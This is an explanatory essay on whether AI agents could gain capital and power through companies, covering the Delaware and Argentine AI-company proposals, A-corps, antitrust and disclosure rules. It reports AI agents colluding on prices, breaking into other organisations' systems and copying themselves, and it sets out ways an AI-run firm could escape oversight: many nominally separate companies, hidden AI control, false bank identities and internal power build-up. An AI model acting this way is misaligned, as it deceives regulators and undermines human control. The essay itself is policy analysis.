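Courts attribute what software does to the person or company that uses it. Under a US federal law of 2000, a contract can be valid even though software made it, provided the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. If an AI bookkeeper accepts a new client, the contract is between the client and the firm, even if no employee has seen it. The firm is also responsible for the AI's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

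Whatever the agent earns belongs to the firm too, and the agent can't go to court to stop the owner from withdrawing it. To have capital of its own, an agent would therefore need a legal person to hold it and some reason to expect that person to keep cooperating.

### What registries, banks and brokers ask

Creating a company takes very little information. Small American businesses usually choose a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called "members" and whose internal rules are in an operating agreement. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that Delaware's certificate for a new LLC must list a registered office and a registered agent, who accepts legal papers for the company, but doesn't have to name the owners. Delaware is stricter about corporations, whose directors must be human.

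The questions get harder when the company needs money.

| Who asks | What they want to know | Difficulty for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| US tax agency | Which individual controls the company | The agent is not an individual |
| Bank, for a personal account | Name, date of birth, address and identification number | It has no date of birth or identity document |
| Bank, for a company account | Whether the company exists, and who owns and runs it | None, if a human owner answers |
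| Broker | Who the customer is, under a written identification programme | The same as at a bank |
| Seller of some private investments | Whether the buyer is wealthy or expert enough to qualify | It has no wealth in its own name |

A US bank must be able to form a reasonable belief that it knows a customer's true identity. According to Arbel and colleagues, before a bank lends to an LLC, it looks the company up in the state registry, finds the people who manage it and contacts them to confirm that the applicant may act for it. This can involve notarised documents or a meeting. A separate rule has required banks since 2018 to identify the beneficial owners of most companies that open accounts, meaning the humans who ultimately own or control a company, even if the paperwork names someone else.

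For a short time the federal government collected this information too. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company created in the United States and kept the requirement only for certain foreign companies that do business there. An American LLC now doesn't have to tell FinCEN who owns it, and in states such as Delaware it doesn't have to tell the company registry either, so the bank's questions matter more. Britain, by contrast, has required new directors to verify their identity with the company registry since November 2025. Large holdings of listed shares have separate disclosure rules.

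In May 2026 a promoter claimed that an AI agent had formed a company in Ohio. A promoter's word is weak evidence, and the claim would prove little even if true, because software that completes a short form has not acquired anything. The claim would be important if the company also had a bank account and no human had answered the bank's questions.

### Control without ownership

Identity checks establish who owns an account but reveal much less about who decides how to use it. Control can separate from ownership in three general ways.

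A human can own a company and willingly follow an agent's instructions. The ownership records are then accurate. A form that requires a beneficial owner can't list the agent, because a beneficial owner is by definition human. However, the agent can't enforce the arrangement. A salary of $200,000 a year may keep the owner loyal while the company is worth $1 million, but if it grew to $1 billion, she could sell it for 5,000 years' pay.

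An existing company can also delegate decisions to an agent, as Andon Labs did when it gave its agent Luna a budget, a credit card and a shop to run. The bank has already checked the company, so the agent doesn't face a new check. The managers can withdraw the agent's authority. But if they have come to depend on the agent, as Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to do, they could lose the business by withdrawing it.

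The third way is through digital assets. A cryptocurrency network carries out a payment for any person or program that has the right private key, a secret number that authorises transfers. Software can therefore control such assets without legally owning them. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes online businesses that ran independently of their human owners, took payment in online currencies and hired people for offline work. But land and listed shares need a legally recognised owner, and the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into bank deposits generally have to identify their customers. If somebody stole an agent's key, the agent would also have no right to sue for the money.

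### Companies with no members

Some lawyers think an agent could get most of the benefits of legal personhood without any change in the law. Bayern (2016), a law professor, argues that modern American LLC laws appear to permit "memberless" companies, whose actions depend only on an agreement or an algorithm. He reasons that because founders are free to write an LLC's internal rules, they could commit the company to carry out whatever a piece of software decides. If the founder then left and the company survived, the software would control a legal person without being one itself.

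One objection is that company laws commonly dissolve an LLC that has no members. Bayern's alternative is a pair of companies that own each other, so that each has a member but neither has a human member. At least one critic thinks the memberless version would fail but accepts that this one might work.

Another objection is that judges would refuse to allow a memberless company. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) considers three reasons they might have: the result is too far outside legal experience, they might fear that robots will take over, and the law exists to promote human rights. He rejects all three as accounts of current law. He may be right about the statutes, but legislators can amend a statute once somebody uses it in a way they dislike. The company would also need a bank account, and a bank would have good reason to refuse one if told truthfully that nobody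 owned or ran the company.

Legal scholars write in Technical.ly that several US states don't require humans to oversee an LLC's operations, and Bayern, Burri and colleagues examine similar possibilities in German, Swiss and British law. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed through software, although people usually hold the voting rights.

According to Arbel and colleagues, LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to be useful mostly for crime, and wants governments to ban algorithms from running businesses. A ban in one place might send such companies to the least regulated country. Arbel and colleagues reply that a large country could still control access to its markets and computing power.

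### Argentina's proposal

According to Mint, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced in the Financial Times that his government was planning a new kind of company that AI would own and run. It would pay low taxes, set its own governance rules and operate without regulation. It could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any.

This would remove the human owner that every ordinary route still requires. The company could hold property in its own name, and nobody could withdraw its profits or sell it. Countries usually recognise companies formed under one another's laws, so the effect might extend beyond Argentina. However, FinCEN's reporting rule now covers only foreign companies. An Argentine company that registered to do business in the United States might have to report its beneficial owners and have no human to name. Foreign banks would also have no human owner to identify.

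Milei traces the limited liability company back to the Dutch East India Company. The Crown granted its English counterpart a trading monopoly, which Parliament later took away. A non-human company would likewise depend on future Argentine governments, so it could not count on escaping regulation.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's plan is more detailed and more cautious. The state matters because 68% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, were incorporated there in 2022. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent.

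| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Owner | Exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware company, partnership or trust, but not another AIC |
| Manager | An AI agent that the member chooses and can modify |
| Capital | Cash or near-cash at least equal to a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and assets that exceed debts by at least that minimum |
| Business | Any lawful purpose except banking |
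| Knowledge and intent | Courts presume that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training, and that it intends the foreseeable results of its acts |
| Member's liability | None beyond the required capital, except in cases such as fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose |
| Dissolution | Automatic if the company has no member; a court can also order it if the company lacks capital, breaks the law or exceeds its stated purpose |

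The dissolution rule would prevent an AIC of the kind Bayern describes. The ownership rule is less strict than it looks, because the member could be an ordinary LLC, which might itself leave its decisions to software. But the draft provides for a member's representative, who must be a living human, and the company's registered agent must keep that person's contact details. The draft also lets only the member sue to enforce the company's rights, so an agent in a dispute with its owner couldn't use the company to sue her.

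At first AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a committee can exempt businesses from some rules. The trial would run for 30 months, and each participant would have up to 24 months to test an idea. Applicants would have to show that they could shut the agent down. Each idea would need a separate application, which the committee would normally decide within 30 days. Those limits would slow an owner who wanted hundreds of different AI businesses, but one approved bookkeeping company could still run as many copies of its agent as it could pay for.

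The sandbox relies heavily on the officials who run it. The Secretary of State would chair the committee and appoint two of its ten voting members, and applicants couldn't appeal its decisions in court. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out a conflict of interest, since Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, who would run the scheme, presented it with John Nay, whose company Norm Ai is helping to build it. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that the state paid Nay's company $10,000 for consulting in September.

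Delaware also has money at stake. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Fasken, says that companies' fees and taxes bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, while Texas and Nevada are competing for its business. The draft sets a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC. At that rate, 20,000 AICs would add only 1% to the $2 billion, so the state would gain much more from a large number of them than from a few closely supervised ones.

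On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, asked Delaware for documents about the plan by 9 November. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, he was concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. Governor Matt Meyer dismissed the request as timed for the election and said the state would wait a few days and then do what was right for its people. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027, so the inquiry's future will depend on a new majority. At the end of November the bill was still a draft, and Delaware's legislature was due to return in January. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs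 the votes of three fifths of the members of each chamber.

### Somebody to sue, and somebody to deter

Supporters of legal status say it makes an AI business easier to hold responsible. Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay argue in Fortune (2026) that a separate company gives courts a defined entity to hold liable for damages. A client who loses money to an AIC would know its name, could sue it and could expect it to have some cash. Regulators could fine it or ask a court to dissolve it. According to Fasken's summary of their case, supporters also argue that without legal status, AI commerce will move offshore, where American authorities have little control over it.

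Critics reply that ordinary companies can already use AI and have people to hold responsible. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the law professor David Hoffman called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Fasken adds that damages are only part of what deters wrongdoing. Managers can also lose their jobs, reputations or freedom, and many have a conscience. An AIC might have no manager whom any of these could deter.

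A hypothetical example shows why the amount of capital matters. An owner puts $100,000 into an AI company. A risky service would let her withdraw $50,000 in profit but has a one-in-ten chance of causing $2 million in damage.

| | If the owner pays for all the damage | If she can lose only her capital |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Average cost of damage to her | $200,000 | $10,000 |
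| Average result | Loss of $150,000 | Gain of $40,000 |

Limited liability makes the service worth offering, even though on average it does four times as much harm as it earns. Ordinary companies create the same temptation, but a human manager who expected the damage might refuse because a court could punish him personally. Delaware could reduce the problem with higher capital requirements or compulsory insurance. The draft also makes an owner liable if she uses the company to wilfully violate the law, but this would be harder to prove if she had left every decision to an agent and never asked what it was doing.

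Legal status would therefore make it easier to punish a company after it has done harm, but could give its owner less reason to prevent that harm. Which effect is larger depends on how much capital the company must hold, and on whether an AI agent will respond to a threat against its company's assets.

### Which AI did it?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think agents can respond to such threats, but only if the law can tell one agent from another. Goldstein and Salib had earlier argued that contract rights would give AIs a reason to keep the peace. In the three authors' opening example, a householder lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the copies no longer exist, and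 nobody recognises the agent named in the logs.

They distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links each action to a human who may be responsible for it, as a bank's customer checks do for payments. Thick identity identifies which AI systems act together as a single agent with stable goals. Thick identity matters when the human took reasonable care and couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do. An employee would have much less reason to hold back from attacking someone if the law could punish only the employer.

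Copies of an AI make thick identity difficult. Arbel and colleagues compare them to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. If both want the same thing and don't mind which of them gets it, Anna might confess so that Betty can carry on. The law would then have to penalise both.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like an AIC, it would have human owners and AI managers. Its owners' names would be on record, and every official act would need a digital signature. The managing AI would hold the main key and could issue narrower permissions, for example to spend up to $100. A bank could check a signature against a public registry in a fraction of a second. Anything an AI did with a valid permission would count as the company's act, so the company couldn't blame a rogue copy.

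Thin identity follows directly from the registry. The argument for thick identity is less obvious:

1. An agent needs resources to achieve its goals, and above all it needs computing power to run.
2. The A-corp holds those resources, and a court can take them if the company causes harm.
3. Anyone with a broad permission can spend the company's money, so the managing AI has reason to give one only to systems that share its goals.
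4. If it chooses badly, systems with different goals will use up the money, and the company will fail.
5. The companies that survive will mostly behave like single agents. A fine on one of them will then fall on the systems that could have prevented the harm.

Courts would only need to know which company had signed, not what was happening inside the models. Nobody has tested this economic prediction, and step 4 could leave many creditors unpaid before the badly organised companies disappeared.

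The mechanism also has gaps that matter for an ordinary plan. Suppose copies with the same goals divide $50 million equally among 500 A-corps. A victim of one company can then recover at most $100,000 of it. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs and capital requirements to discourage this, and courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable. A human owner could also withdraw all the profits, leaving the agent with little to lose. Agents might avoid A-corps altogether, so Arbel and colleagues want the law to make registration compulsory and to require businesses to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it.

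Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that an AI might behave well only until it had enough resources to defy the law. They answer that an A-corp's wealth would be visible and could be confiscated, and that other A-corps would help defend the legal order they profited from. This answer is more convincing for an AI that would otherwise gather resources in secret than for one carrying out an ordinary plan, which would gain power by accumulating resources lawfully. A-corps would make lawful accumulation easier, and Arbel and colleagues would rely on taxes, licences and voters to limit it.

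### How strong the gate is

An agent with no human help couldn't honestly open a bank account, take title to land or hold listed shares, and these matter most for owning capital. It could perhaps register a company or control some cryptocurrency, and it might buy computing from a seller who didn't ask who it was. It might also use a false identity, but a bank that discovered the fraud could freeze everything in the account, and the risk would grow with the number of accounts and the years they stayed open. That makes it hard to build a large, lasting fortune this way.

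Human help removes most of the barriers that identity requirements create for AI. In an essay for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern observes that one cooperating person is enough to authorise software to run a single-member LLC. Running more copies of the AI doesn't require more people, since one company with one bank account can use 500 AI bookkeepers as easily as five. An agent that already manages an established company's money doesn't need to find a new owner.

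The main legal limit on the agent would then be the owner's power to dismiss it and keep the assets. That power is considerable, but it protects other people only if the owner notices a problem and is willing to give up the income, or if a court or regulator forces her to act. Delaware's draft would keep such an owner, while Argentina's proposal would allow companies without one.

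## Antitrust, disclosure rules and political backlash

An owner who profits from an AI-run firm may not want to restrain it, but courts, regulators and voters can act without her consent. Antitrust law limits how firms gain and use market power. Disclosure rules make some of firms' dealings public, and legislators can pass new laws when enough people object to a firm.

### What triggers each check

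The table gives the main US federal rules and their 2026 thresholds.

| Check | Trigger | Time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | In general, a purchase that leaves the buyer with more than $133.9 million of another company's shares or assets | At least 30 days; a detailed review often takes about a year | Can stop a purchase before it happens |
| Monopolisation law | A firm gains or keeps a monopoly by shutting out competitors | Years | Can change the firm's conduct or break it up |
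| Law on agreements | Competitors agree to fix prices or divide up customers | Months to years | Fines, damages and sometimes prison |
| Shareholding disclosure | A person or group acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | Usually five business days | Shows who is buying |
| Lobbying disclosure | A firm with its own lobbyists expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter | 45 days to register, then quarterly reports | Shows who is paying, and on which issues |

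The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share merger review. They have to prove only that a purchase may substantially lessen competition, not that the buyer has done anything wrong.

Monopolisation law doesn't ban monopolies themselves, so a firm that wins 90% of a market by offering a better or cheaper service has broken no law. Google relies on this principle in its current appeal, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). An AI-run firm that prepared tax returns for $20 and won every client in the country would therefore be safe, but it would be at risk if it paid makers of accounting software to lock out its competitors.

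Courts also examine one market at a time. A firm with a tenth of each of several hundred markets, such as bookkeeping and insurance, might be the most powerful company in the country without having a monopoly in any of them.

Lobbying disclosure rules also have a gap. A firm has to register only if it has a lobbyist, which federal law defines as an individual who makes more than one contact with officials and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying. If an AI reads the bills and drafts the letters, the humans who sign them may never reach 20%. Congress could close this gap with a short amendment.

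### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Early in 1872 the company bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland in less than two months. It got secret discounts from railways, built pipelines and cut prices where competitors were weak. By about 1880 it controlled around 90% of American oil refining. Some of the firms it bought kept trading under their old names, so customers who wanted to avoid Standard Oil could end up buying from it.

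Ohio sued Standard Oil of Ohio in 1890, and two years later the state's supreme court ordered the company to leave the trust that held the group together. The owners eventually regrouped under a holding company in New Jersey, which had changed its law to let one company own others. Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, in 1890, but the federal government did not use it against Standard Oil until 1906. By then the journalist Ida Tarbell had published a detailed history of the company's methods. In May 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to dissolve the group, which split into 34 companies.

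Competition had already reduced Standard Oil's share of refining to about 64% by that time, partly because other companies had moved faster into new oil fields in Texas. In the breakup, each shareholder received a proportional stake in all 34 successor companies, and Rockefeller became richer as the shares rose. Over time, however, he and his colleagues lost the ability to manage the companies together. A breakup might do less to an AI-run group, because its successors could all keep renting the same model.

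### Google and Meta

The recent cases against Google and Meta took less time than the one against Standard Oil, but none has led to a breakup. The starting dates in the table are debatable, since firms rarely begin breaking the law on a particular day.

| Case | Conduct at issue began | Government sued | Trial court's ruling | Outcome | Years from conduct to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1872, Cleveland purchases | 1906 | 1909, illegal | Split into 34 companies in 1911 | 39 |
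| Google search | 2005, payments to Apple | 2020 | 2024, illegal monopoly | Limits on exclusive contracts and an order to share data, from 2026 | 21 |
| Google advertising | 2008, purchase of DoubleClick | 2023 | 2025, two illegal monopolies | Rules of conduct, ordered in 2026 | 18 |
| Meta | 2012, purchase of Instagram | 2020 | 2025, no monopoly | None | No remedy |

In the search case, the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but the judge refused. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that in May Google still hadn't had to share any data because nobody had settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards. Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that at the end of October the judge was worried that the preparations were still taking too long.

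In the advertising case, Google had tied the software that websites use to sell advertising space to the exchange where they sell it, so websites had difficulty using one without the other. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that the judge did not find the DoubleClick purchase anticompetitive by itself and thought a breakup "neither realistic nor needed". Google must instead end the tie and give competing software access to the exchange's bids, while a monitor checks Google's documents and code. The government asked for 15 years of such rules and got six, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. In November the two sides were still arguing over the wording of the final judgment.

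Meta won the FTC's antitrust case against it. The FTC argued that Meta had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove competitors, but regulators hadn't opposed either purchase at the time. By the trial, TikTok had become a major competitor. Gulf News' *Monopoly case* reports that Americans were spending only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' content, and that the judge decided the case on the market as it stood at the time of the trial. The FTC has appealed, and *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court will hear that case and Google's search appeal in January 2027.

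US enforcers have failed in all three recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. The milder remedies don't seem to have frightened investors. Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* reports that shares in Google's parent company rose 45% in the year after the search remedy, adding $1.3 trillion to its value, although enthusiasm about AI probably explains much of that.

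### Whether growth can outrun a case

Once the government sued, it took about four to five and a half years to get a remedy against Standard Oil or Google. The wait before the lawsuit was much longer, at 34 years for Standard Oil and 15 for each Google case. Most of Standard Oil's wait came before Congress had passed a law to sue under. If the courts had worked twice as fast, the total time for the Google search case would have fallen from 21 years to about 18.

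A firm that doubled in size every year would grow 32-fold during a five-year case. Few firms can keep that up, but Anthropic's revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025. A company must obey court orders however much it has grown, and a judge can impose a temporary ban within weeks or months if the harm is urgent. But the final order may arrive too late to restore competition, or the market may change so much during the case that the government loses, as it did against Meta.

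Fast change also makes judges cautious about breakups. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reports that the judge in the advertising case doubted anyone could predict the market three to five years ahead. Appeals would probably have delayed a forced sale for years, while rules of conduct could take effect within a year. An AI-run firm in a fast-moving industry could benefit from the same reasoning.

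The European Union's Digital Markets Act offers a quicker method for large online platforms, because a company that is big enough must follow a list of rules without regulators first having to prove that it did anything wrong. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), the European Commission put Google under the Act in September 2023, with full compliance required six months later. But the Commission didn't fine Google for violations until July 2026, when the penalties totaled €890 million. Google is now challenging orders to share search data and open its Android phones to competing AI assistants.

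The older European procedure is as slow as the American one. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* describes a case about contracts that Google used between 2006 and 2016. The Commission fined Google in 2019, a court cancelled the fine in 2024, and in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended overturning the 2024 ruling. The courts have still not settled whether Google will have to pay, twenty years after the conduct began.

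### Many small firms run by one model

An AI-run firm could avoid merger review by opening branches instead of buying competitors, or by buying only small competitors. If it bought 200 bookkeeping firms from different owners for $5 million each, it would spend $1 billion without making a single purchase large enough to report. Antitrust agencies can still challenge small purchases if they find out about them. The FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners in 2023 after it had bought more than a dozen medical practices in Texas, but by then the purchases had been going on for about a decade.

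Merger review rules do count companies controlled by the same person as one buyer. Control means holding half of a company's votes, having a right to half of its profits or assets, or being able to appoint half of its directors, depending on the type of company. Five hundred companies with different owners therefore count as 500 buyers, even if copies of one model make every decision in all of them.

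The same problem affects shareholdings. Eleven companies that each bought 4.9% of a listed insurer would together hold 53.9% of it, but none would pass the 5% disclosure threshold alone. They would have to report as a group if they were acting together, which the Securities and Exchange Commission says doesn't require an express agreement. Investors who independently make the same choice aren't a group. If the companies bought because copies of one model had each rated the insurer as undervalued from public information, a regulator would have trouble deciding whether they were a group. Identity checks by banks wouldn't settle this, since each company would have a real human owner.

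### Prices that rise without an agreement

Antitrust law similarly lets one company set a single price for all its branches but forbids separate companies from agreeing on prices. Courts generally allow competitors to watch one another and charge similar prices as long as they have not agreed to do so, as petrol stations on the same road often do.

Pricing software may keep prices high without an agreement between sellers. The economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their sellers used Q-learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. After enough training, the programs charged more than competitive prices without communicating. When one cut its price, the other cut its own as a punishment, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

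Some economists doubted that pricing algorithms would collude in real markets because the algorithms needed long training, but language models don't need it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two simulated firms an AI agent each and told the agents to maximise long-term profit. Each agent could see both firms' past prices and its own sales. The agents weren't told to cooperate and couldn't message each other, but they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. The pattern also held with GPT-5.2, a newer model.

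Small changes in the instructions had large effects. When the instructions repeated that profit was what mattered, profits came close to what a monopoly owning both firms would earn. When they mentioned instead that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more, which is good evidence that fear of a price war helped keep prices high.

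*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which AI agents chose how much of several products to sell. The agents divided the market between them, so each could face less competition for the products it kept.

High prices aren't inevitable, however. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of an identical product, where every customer buys from the cheaper one. Most ordinary learning programs ended up charging close to cost. Language models that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Models that saw a summary and updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. The paper concludes that a regulator would need to know how a firm uses a model, as well as which model it uses and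 what instructions it gives.

These experiments involved very few sellers. Five hundred independent bookkeepers would find it much harder to keep fees high, because each could gain many clients by undercutting the rest, and high fees would attract new competitors. The results are more relevant to towns or industries with two or three large firms.

Existing law would be hard to apply to such cases. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests argued that Las Vegas hotels had broken the law by using the same pricing software, but a federal appeals court ruled that licensing it separately was not an unlawful agreement to restrain trade. The Justice Department had more success against RealPage, whose software recommended rents using private data from competing landlords. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that would restrict RealPage's use of recent private data. Prosecutors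 would have fewer grounds to object if competitors used copies of a general-purpose model that had access only to public prices.

Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has had rules on pricing algorithms that two or more businesses use and that rely on competitors' data. These rules could cover a rented language model, but a plaintiff still has to show that there was an agreement or that someone coerced a business into adopting a price. New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools several owners' data and recommends prices. The ban doesn't require proof that the landlords agreed, but it covers only homes.

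Companies can't avoid antitrust questions by saying they don't understand their own software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was describing what a company must do to show it takes antitrust law seriously. Prosecutors would still need evidence of an agreement to win a price-fixing case.

### Power built behind closed doors

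Merger filings and share disclosures apply when a firm deals with others, so they reveal little about what an AI company does with its own systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that such a company could build up great power before outsiders noticed:

1. The company uses its best AI internally and doesn't sell it, partly to keep it from competitors. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.
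2. The AI speeds up the company's research. If it tripled the yearly rate of improvement in algorithms from threefold to ninefold, a year's progress would take six months.
3. These gains come from better software, so the company doesn't need the extra chips or buildings that outsiders look for.
4. With a mostly artificial workforce, the company could outcompete human-run businesses in almost any industry it entered.
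5. Regulators would be too slow to respond, and trade unions would have little influence over a company with few workers.

This scenario is hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues say that very little is publicly known about how AI companies use their systems internally. The first three steps also describe research rather than an ordinary plan. The company has to act publicly at the fourth step, because it can't take over an industry without customers, suppliers and competitors noticing. But it could be far ahead by then, leaving much less time for a lawsuit.

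A firm carrying out an ordinary plan would instead hide that an AI makes most of its decisions. None of the disclosure rules in the opening table requires firms to report this.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of the problem. It requires the largest AI developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The companies write the assessments themselves. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

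### The backlash of 2026

Public concern about AI grew in 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. A poll reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

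Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions calls from technology executives and employees for the government to intervene, especially in the development of the most advanced models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI delayed its newest model over safety concerns the same month, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. The incidents themselves may have done more than these calls to cause the delay.

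The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, but did not say whether it had found any violations. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. It concerns harm to consumers, not market power. It could lead to penalties or promises of better safeguards, but it isn't designed to limit a company's size.

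States have been more willing to act. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. New York's AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Both measures make accidents harder to conceal, but neither would stop a profitable, well-behaved firm from expanding.

Local residents can have a more direct effect, because AI needs data centres and data centres usually need planning permission. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Most objections concern electricity bills, water and noise. A developer can often try another county, so one refusal delays construction more than it reduces the total built. A statewide or national ban would be harder to avoid.

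The federal government has refused to slow AI development. President Trump says AI is vital to national interests, and his new "Super Intelligence Force" is meant to coordinate federal work on it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By late 2026, the backlash had produced more investigations, reporting duties and delays, but no general limit on growth.

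### Opposition or protection

This history may show that visible power creates opposition. Standard Oil united small refiners, journalists, state prosecutors and eventually a president against it, although many of them had little else in common. Growing concern about AI has likewise brought together state governments, industry employees and people who don't want a data centre next door. If so, an AI-run firm would meet more resistance as it grew, as one of Mowshowitz's readers suspected.

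The other reading is that companies can use their power to secure political protection. Customers like low prices, towns want jobs, and governments want tax revenue and an advantage over other countries. AI companies and investors funded political committees this year, and the federal government already treats their industry as a national asset. Parliament protected the East India Company for similar reasons, though it later took control of the company.

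Both readings can be true of the same company at different times. Standard Oil had friends in Congress while it was growing. One of them, Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio, had received payments from the company. The newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst revealed the payments in 1908, and the scandal helped end Foraker's Senate career. The payments were useful to Standard Oil only while they were secret. An AI-run firm would have the same reason to hide how much it owned and whom it paid, and could do so more easily if hundreds of companies with different owners all followed one model's advice.
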